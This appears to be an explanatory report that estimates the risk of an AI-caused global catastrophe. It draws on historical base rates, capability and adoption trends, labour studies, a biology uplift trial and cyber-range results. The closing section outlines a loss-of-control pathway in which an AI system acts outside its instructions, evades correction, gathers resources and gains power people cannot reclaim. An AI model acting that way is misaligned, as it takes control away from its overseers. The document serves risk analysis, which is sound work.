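### From a yearly rate to a century

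A probability of 2% a year sounds small, but it applies again every year. If the probability of a catastrophe in any one year is p, the probability of avoiding it that year is 1 − p. The probability of avoiding it for n years running is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The probability of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a catastrophe that kills 1% of humanity, the yearly probability p is 0.02. The probability of avoiding one for a century is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so the probability of at least one is about 87%. For a catastrophe that kills 10%, p is 0.002 and the probability over a century is about 18%. Multiplying the yearly rate by the number of years is a fair approximation when the product is small. Steinhardt does this when he puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% in the next 25 years at about 5% (the full formula gives 4.9%). For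 the 2% rate over a century, multiplying would give an impossible 200%.

These results look more precise than they are, because they rest on only 11 events. If catastrophes strike at random, any underlying rate between about 1% and 4% a year could plausibly have produced 11 of them in five centuries. The probability of at least one catastrophe in a century would be 63% at the lower rate and 98% at the higher.

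The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant and that one catastrophe does not make another more likely. Wars spread disease and cause famine, so the second assumption is at best approximate. Steinhardt tested the first assumption and could not reject a constant rate between 1500 and 1900, but his data have gaps. The recorded rate jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s in every category, which he attributes mainly to better records. If he is right, the true rate in earlier centuries was higher than the recorded rate.

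The period since 1950 has been calmer. His larger set has nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, and one of each in the second half. Better farming and food storage plausibly explain the decline in famines, and their effect will probably last. It is harder to know whether the largest disasters have also become less likely. If the chance of a strict catastrophe had stayed at 2% a year, there would still be about a 22% chance (0.98^75) of going 75 years without one, so the calm is weak evidence that the rate has fallen.

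### Why a few events carry most of the deaths

The severity of disasters is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large events are rare but common enough to dominate the total. Human heights, by contrast, cluster around an average, and no adult is ten times as tall as another. Clauset and Woodard (2012) point out in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* that the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest terrorist attack. Steinhardt's 17 strict catastrophes have the same pattern, even though all of them are extreme. Together they killed about 414 million people, and four events caused about two-thirds of the deaths: the Black Death, the Second World War, the 1918 influenza and the Plague of Justinian.

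Researchers usually describe the sizes of such events with a power law. Above some minimum size, the probability that an event exceeds size x is proportional to 1 ÷ x^α, where a smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare, so each tenfold range of severity contributes the same number of expected deaths. When α is below 1, the higher ranges contribute more.

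Marani and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimated this exponent from a record of epidemics since 1600. They measured each epidemic's intensity as its deaths divided by the world's population and by its duration. The exponent was about 0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. Each tenfold step up in intensity therefore adds about twice as much expected harm as the one before. They estimated that a person has about a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in their lifetime, and warned that the yearly probability of extreme epidemics could rise up to threefold in coming decades as people have more contact with animal diseases.

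When the exponent is below 1, the mathematical average is infinite. The average toll of the recorded events therefore never converges, and one new disaster can raise it sharply. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb reached a similar result for 72 epidemics over 2,500 years in *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020). Real death tolls cannot exceed the number of people alive, and Cirillo and Taleb built this limit into their earlier work on 2,000 years of war. The average they obtained was finite but considerably higher than the average of the recorded wars, since the worst possible war has probably not happened. They also found no statistical support for the claim that large wars have become less frequent.

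The typical pandemic or war is therefore a poor yardstick for AI. Most epidemics kill few people, so using the median one as the standard leaves out most of the harm. But the heavy tail in the data on epidemics and wars does not show that the harms of AI have one too.

### Harms known only from models

After pandemics, people most often compare AI with nuclear war and severe climate change, but these are mostly missing from the historical record. The only nuclear attacks so far were on two cities in 1945, and the warming that climate scientists fear most has not happened yet. Estimates of how many people either could kill come from models rather than counts of actual deaths, so they depend on the models' assumptions.

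The largest estimates of deaths from nuclear war are for famine caused by soot blocking sunlight, rather than for the blasts. The soot would stay in the upper atmosphere for years because rain could not wash it out. Xia and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) simulated six wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. They used a climate model to estimate the cooling, and crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country could produce. They then calculated how many people that food could support, assuming international trade had stopped.

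In the smallest war, about 250 million people would be without food two years later. A larger war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion, and a war between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. The last figure is over seventy times the death toll of the Second World War. The same study's estimate for people killed directly by the explosions in a US-Russia war is roughly 360 million.

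The soot estimate is the weakest part of this reasoning. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fires after a limited war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere, too little to cool the climate seriously. The amount depends on how densely a city is built and how fiercely it burns, and no one can test this at full scale. The assumption about food could also be wrong in either direction. Some trade might survive, and people could eat grain that they now feed to animals. But the estimate assumes that those with food would share it in the way that keeps the most people alive, which a country in chaos might not do.

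Climate change has already killed people, but separating those deaths from the ones ordinary heatwaves and harvest failures would have caused also requires a model. WHO has projected about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. Daniel Bressler, in *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), estimated 83 million excess deaths from temperature alone by 2100 if the world warms by 4.1°C, which is more than current policies are likely to cause. On these figures climate change easily passes the threshold of 10 million deaths, but it would not be a strict catastrophe in Steinhardt's sense. Bressler's model projects about 4.6 million deaths a year at the end of the century, and even a decade at that rate would kill less than 0.5% of humanity.

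Kemp and colleagues (2022) object in *Climate Endgame* that such estimates leave out the most dangerous possibilities. They argue that researchers have studied warming above 3°C too little given how likely it is, and have rarely asked how famine, war, disease and extreme weather might make one another worse. In one projection they discuss, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million now. The projection assumes high emissions and high population growth, and it counts people living in extreme heat, not deaths from it. Still, their objection weakens RAND's argument from the lack of published studies in which climate change kills a quarter of humanity at once. If few researchers have looked for such an outcome, the lack of studies is only modest evidence against it.

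### Where the record runs out

Only survivors can write history, so our records would show no human extinction whether the risk had been tiny or fairly large. Steinhardt partly avoids this problem by looking at other species, whose extinctions humans can observe. The fossil record suggests about one extinction per species every million years, which for humans would mean a probability of about 0.01% a century. The rate was far higher for mammals that met a capable new competitor. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, roughly a third of mammal species died out, compared with about 4% at the normal rate. The review that Steinhardt follows attributes this mainly to humans. Which of these two rates better applies to humanity is a matter of judgement.

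A new hazard has hardly any record. When an event has not happened in n years, statisticians often use the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on its yearly probability at about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, so we cannot rule out a probability of 3.6% a year from the record alone. That probability would make a nuclear attack almost certain over a century. Experts forecasting nuclear war therefore have to rely largely on other evidence, such as near misses and the state of relations between the nuclear powers.

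The rule is useless for AI. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, and four years without a catastrophe would be compatible with a yearly probability of more than 50%. That figure is implausibly high, but the lack of an AI catastrophe so far is still very weak evidence that the risk is low. Analysts who want a base rate for AI have to take one from a broader class of events, and the estimate depends on which class they choose. New technologies have caused no catastrophes by Steinhardt's definition, but if AI is classed as a new kind of self-replicator, the class includes the Black Death and the estimate will be much higher.

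## Measuring how fast AI is changing work and society

Whether AI is a rapid-onset shock depends on how fast its harms grow. But people who say AI is moving fast may mean that AI systems are becoming more capable, that more people are using them, or that work and daily life are changing as a result. These changes can happen decades apart. A model may be able to draft a sound contract long before most law firms pay for it, and the firms may use it for years before contracts become cheaper or junior lawyers struggle to find jobs.

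### What AI systems can do

The best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, defines it as the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

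METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. The actual results are less smooth than the curve. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

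In January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon at under 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025). The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the 89-day doubling time is probably a little too short.

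Long horizons have since become very hard to measure. METR can only find a model's limit with tasks that the model fails, and it has few of those left. Of the 228 tasks in the January suite, 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

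The same proportional increase in task length can add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This probably makes recent progress more impressive. By Lee's figures, models took 21 months to get from 4 minutes to 40, a range over most of which difficulty hardly rises, and then less than a year to get from 40 minutes to more than 5 hours.

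Witkin's *Against the METR graph* rejects METR's time-horizon measure almost entirely. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic, since they involve no other people and mistakes rarely carry a penalty, and that METR based its human completion times on a small, biased sample of its peers. The second objection affects the estimated length of the horizon more than its growth rate. If all the human times were double what they should be, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The first objection is more serious because models may be improving faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones.

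METR has begun to test this in an update published on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports continued exponential growth on some capabilities but weaker results where the work required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

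A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from many different tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Over the last two years of that period, it rose by about 14 points a year.

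Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on this index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, a little slower than METR's fastest estimate. The rule comes from models that METR had already measured, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Capability on real work

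AI companies have recently begun to publish how well their models perform on real tasks from employees. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

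Naam uses these data to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. He calculates that at 80% success the horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes a generous adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from the benchmarks gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the code, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave the benchmark horizons three or four times as long.

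He also finds that the real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. This finding depends on the success rate he chose. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so at a lower success rate, the length of task they could manage roughly doubled, or more, in seven months. Models are quickly getting better at doing long tasks some of the time, but are improving more slowly at doing short tasks nearly every time, which an employer needs in order to leave them unsupervised.

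AI is improving rapidly by any ordinary standard, including at real work, but it is still far less capable at real work than the headline time horizons suggest.

### How widely people use AI

OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. Few products have spread so quickly. But these figures include people who send only one message a week, and people could use ChatGPT on phones and computers they already owned, without new wiring, machinery or training.

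Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks, and the share that said yes rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. Earlier figures, of 10% or less, came from a narrower question about producing goods and services, so joining the two series would create a false jump. At six percentage points a year, half of American firms would be using AI in early 2031, but this is a straight-line projection, and new technologies often spread faster midway through adoption than at the start. The survey also counts firms rather than workers, so a small shop has the same weight as a bank.

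Counts of users or firms do not measure how much work AI does. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that nearly 40% of working-age American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are now old, and the hours have surely risen, but there is still a gap between trying a tool and relying on it. Use is much heavier at OpenAI, where the median researcher's daily use of AI in October 2026 would have cost an outside customer $2,400, up 62% in a month. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth a day.

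AI use has spread extraordinarily fast among consumers and inside AI companies, and moderately fast among firms in general.

### What has changed in jobs and output

The clearest sign that AI is affecting employment is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) examined payroll records covering millions of American workers. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI can do, and compared people of different ages in the same firms so that a bad year for one company would not distort the result. They found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations showed no such decline. An August 2026 update put the gap at 19%.

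AI may not have caused all of the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic stopped recruiting juniors around the time ChatGPT appeared. Comparing workers within each firm removes some of this effect, but it doesn't account for a general decision to hire fewer beginners in particular jobs. The gap has widened since 2025, which is harder to attribute to a shock from 2022.

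The same update found no widespread displacement of workers, and other studies had similar results. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel and colleagues, 2025), from Yale University's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, measured how quickly Americans were moving between occupations. The mix of jobs had changed only slightly faster than it did when the internet arrived, and some of the change began before ChatGPT was released. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records. It found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours, and ruled out average effects of more than about 1%. Both studies predate the most capable agents, so they are better evidence about the effects of early chatbots than about AI's effects in 2026.

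A large effect on a small group can easily go unnoticed in national figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that young people in exposed jobs are 2% of all workers and that a fifth of them lose their jobs and find no other work. National unemployment would rise by only 0.4 percentage points, well within its normal variation over a year or two. The lack of a general rise in unemployment rules out a large shock across the economy, but not serious trouble for particular groups.

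Output has also risen less than activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. Writing code is only one stage of making software. People must also decide what to build, check it, fix it and persuade others to use it, and these stages limit the overall gain.

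Figures up to August 2026 show a modest change in aggregate outcomes, but the change may already be fast for young people looking for a first job in an occupation exposed to AI.

### Earlier changes by the same measures

Electricity is the usual example of slow diffusion. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until about 1920. Paul David explains the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, but this gained them little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That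 often required a new building. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's first power stations opened.

The early industrial revolution was also slow in aggregate, but it hurt some workers badly. Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009) estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. For two generations, most of the gain went to the owners of capital. Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1820, and by the usual estimates only about 43,000 were left in 1850. Their pay collapsed well before their numbers did, so a count of jobs alone would have missed the early harm.

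The "China shock" is a closer comparison in duration and shows how local such harm can be. American imports from China grew rapidly after the 1990s, especially once China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) estimated that the United States lost between 2.0 and 2.4 million jobs to this competition from 1999 to 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses. Even the higher figure averages about 17,000 jobs a month, or around 1% of the more than 1.5 million people whom employers nationwide lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

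But the losses fell heavily on towns that made furniture, clothing, toys and electronics. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared 722 local labour markets and found that each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points. Many of the workers did not move or retrain, though economists had expected them to. Autor, Dorn and Hanson reported in 2021 that employment in the worst-hit places was still depressed in 2019, nearly a decade after the growth in imports had levelled off.

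| Change | Capability | Use | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrification in the US | Commercial power from 1882 | Half of factory power by about 1920 | Productivity surge in the 1920s |
| Mechanised weaving in Britain | First power looms in the 1780s | Widespread by the 1830s and 1840s | About 200,000 handloom jobs gone, 1820–1850 |
| China shock in the US | Not a new technology | Imports grew fastest from about 2001 to 2010 | 2.0–2.4 million jobs in 12 years, in particular towns |
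| Generative AI in the US | Task length doubling in about 3–7 months | 22% of firms by July 2026 | 19% employment gap for the young in exposed jobs |

AI has spread through firms faster than electricity did, but its measured effect on jobs is still smaller than that of the China shock. Job losses from the China shock were concentrated in particular places, while those from AI have so far been concentrated in particular age groups and occupations. A 23-year-old programmer can probably change careers more easily than a 50-year-old furniture worker who owns a house in a declining town. But if AI eliminates entry-level jobs in many careers at once, young workers may have fewer careers to move into.

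### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will follow roughly the course of electricity. They call AI "normal" because they think its effects will take decades and people can remain in control of it. A technology that is normal in this sense can still be important, as electricity was in changing nearly everything.

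Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new methods, building products on them, adopting those products and reorganising work around them. Each step has its own obstacles. Before a hospital can use a diagnostic model that has passed a medical exam, it has to know how often the model fails on the hospital's own patients, who is liable, how the model fits into a doctor's day and whether regulators will allow it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that this process is slower where mistakes would be more dangerous. Better models do not remove these limits, because people and institutions have to do much of the work.

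This argument has so far fit the evidence on firms, jobs and software releases well, but it is weaker as a forecast. Unlike electricity, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent might eventually help to rewrite a company's software, train its staff and check its own errors. Most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are also weakest inside AI companies, which have skilled users, few regulators to satisfy and strong reasons to adopt their own tools immediately.

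### The case that AI speeds up its own development

Others argue that AI progress could accelerate inside those companies even if hospitals and law firms adopt AI slowly. AI systems could help researchers build better AI systems, which could then help even more. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

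The strongest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed staff and examined data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing power used to train models) was not the cause.

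METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, the estimate implies that it would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The two findings suggest different explanations, but they may be compatible, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs.

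Anthropic's own employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, and simple arithmetic shows why even a true figure of 12 would not make the company 12 times as fast. If AI speeds up a share f of the work 12-fold and the rest takes as long as before:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ 12)

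With f at 55%, the result is about 2. Even if AI made that 55% instantaneous, the result would be only 2.2, because the remaining 45% would take as long as before. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same kind of limit in the wider economy. AI would speed up its own development dramatically only if it also took over the remaining work, including choosing research directions and judging results. In METR's November tests, models were weakest at that kind of work.

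The measurement has further weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals for part of the period. The blogger thezvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results for public models alone could reflect a single jump in 2026 followed by a return to the old pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

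Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the reply of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help others go faster. He may be right, but readers must then trust METR, whose access depends on Anthropic's permission. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident of this because it had changed its mind several times during the assessment.

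### Observations that would decide between them

Both accounts could be right for a while, with rapid progress inside a few companies and slow change outside them, but they lead to different predictions about what happens next.

| What to watch | Favours a normal technology | Favours self-acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| The Epoch index for all developers | Stays near 14 points a year, or slows | Rises well above that without a matching rise in spending |
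| Research tasks at AI companies | Agents still need people to choose the work and check it | Agents complete whole projects, including the choice of question |
| Horizon at 80% success on real work | Remains under an hour for years | Doubles every few months |
| Share of firms and working hours using AI | Climbs steadily over a decade or more | Jumps within a year or two |
| Software released per unit of code written | Stays low | Catches up with the code |
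| Employment | Losses stay within a few groups | The gap spreads to older workers and less exposed jobs |

The measures in the first three rows could change within a year, and companies already hold the data. The last three change more slowly and are easier to misread. An economist in 1905 could have seen almost no effect on factory productivity after two decades of electric power and wrongly concluded that there would never be one. A sudden fall in employment could equally come from an ordinary recession, so it would count as evidence for self-acceleration only if it were largest in the occupations and firms that use AI most.

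## Judging whether AI could cause a global catastrophe

AI could kill millions of people only if a plausible series of events could lead from an AI system to the deaths. Rapid progress in AI does not show that such a series exists. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces one for each of six AI risks, from a hazard to an event to a consequence. For weapons, the hazard is a model that can help make them, the event is the release of a chemical or biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

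Each of these stages contains several steps, and the harm happens only if every step succeeds. Some steps have already happened in the real world, and researchers have demonstrated others in tests. The rest are supported only by arguments that they could happen. People often treat good evidence for an early step, such as a model's high score on a virology exam, as if it were evidence for the later ones.

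No AI failure or AI-assisted attack has yet caused mass casualties, as sceptics point out, but a few years without a disaster is weak evidence that the risk is low. Smaller events are more informative. Epidemics and wars produce many small disasters for every large one, and if AI resembles them, breaches, accidents and failed attacks should come before a catastrophe. Several such breaches happened in 2026, although nobody is known to have died in them.

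### AI-assisted biological weapons

To cause a pandemic deliberately, someone has to want one, learn what to do, obtain materials, make a pathogen that spreads between people, and release it. The pathogen then has to spread faster than governments respond. The evidence is strongest for this last step, since the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 each killed tens of millions of people. There are also precedents for intent, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. Its biological attacks killed nobody, and it turned to nerve gas.

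Whether AI could have helped the cult to succeed is disputed. At a RAND event in 2024, the researcher Jeff Alstott argued that a lack of information and knowledge had been the main barrier to such weapons, and that AI could remove it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments of both sides, records the opposite view that chatbots add nothing meaningful to ordinary sources and that real weapons need practical expertise AI cannot supply. On this view, capable groups also avoid biological weapons because they could not protect themselves from them.

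In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus.

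All the participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants received no instructions for the experiments and no training on the equipment, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

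The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

But the trial does not rule out that AI helps, because so few people succeeded in either group that it had little chance of detecting a difference. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With the low rates they got, they would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

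AI seems to have helped more with the earlier stages. In the group with AI, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

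The models also made mistakes that beginners would find hard to notice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Heavy users were no more successful at growing cells than light users. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like, which is hard to explain in text.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some respects, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. But the models are now more than a year old, and a determined group could spend much longer than eight weeks. The trial also provides no evidence about people who already have a biology degree.

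The most recent evidence about such people comes from the developers. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests of uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger in that document. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published.

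Researchers also disagree about how much of a barrier is posed by tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice rather than from instructions. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely on this barrier too heavily. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. Making explosives is very different from making a contagious virus, but the trial partly supports the paper's argument. More than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it takes tacit knowledge. Nearly everyone failed the later tasks, with or without AI.

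The possibility of 10 million deaths by this route therefore depends on one uncertain step, whether AI will enable someone who could not otherwise make a pandemic pathogen to make one. In September 2025, Chin knew of no credible claim that a model had suggested a new way to make a biological weapon. But an attacker would not need a new method if AI could help more people use a known one.

### Attacks on and failures of infrastructure

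To kill on this scale, a cyberattacker would have to enter many networks, reach the controls of physical equipment, and keep electricity, water or other essential services down long enough for people to die. There is much better evidence for the early steps than for the later ones.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures the early steps in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that people or AI agents can attack without harming anyone. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested seven models on a 32-step attack against a company network. The attack would take a human expert about 14 hours. With the same amount of computing, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In April the Institute reported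 that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

The researchers also tested models on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery. The best models completed fewer than one and a half steps on average. These results cover models released up to February 2026 and are probably out of date. In September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk, the highest in its safety framework. It released to the public only a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

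The ranges are easier to attack than most well-protected networks because nobody is defending them and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the agent. A model that succeeds in a range can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended company, but that is much easier than shutting down a country. Defenders can also use AI, for example to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them.

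Past disruptions give a rough idea of what happens after a successful attack. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. The August 2003 blackout in North America lasted about a day in New York City, which had about 8 million people, and Anderson and Bell later estimated about 90 excess deaths there. If the whole world lost power and people died at the same rate, about 90,000 would die each day, and the total would reach 10 million after nearly four months.

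The real death rate would rise as water, food, fuel and medicine ran out, so a much shorter worldwide blackout might be enough. But an attacker would have to stop repairs in many countries at once, perhaps by destroying equipment such as large transformers, which can take years to replace. There is no evidence that any AI system could do this.

A failure could also happen without an attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world on the same day. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations, but most affected organisations recovered within days. AI did not cause this failure, but a fault in a widely used AI model could spread similarly.

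Such a failure would reach Bostrom and Cirkovic's economic threshold if it cost $10 trillion, roughly a month of the world's economic output. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, so an AI failure would have to cost nearly two thousand times that amount.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The boldest claims about AI concern this route. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that AI systems far more capable than people could disempower humanity while pursuing their own goals, which would probably lead to human extinction. For this to happen, a system would first have to act outside its instructions on real computers, then evade correction, obtain the resources to keep operating, and gain power that people could not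 take back.

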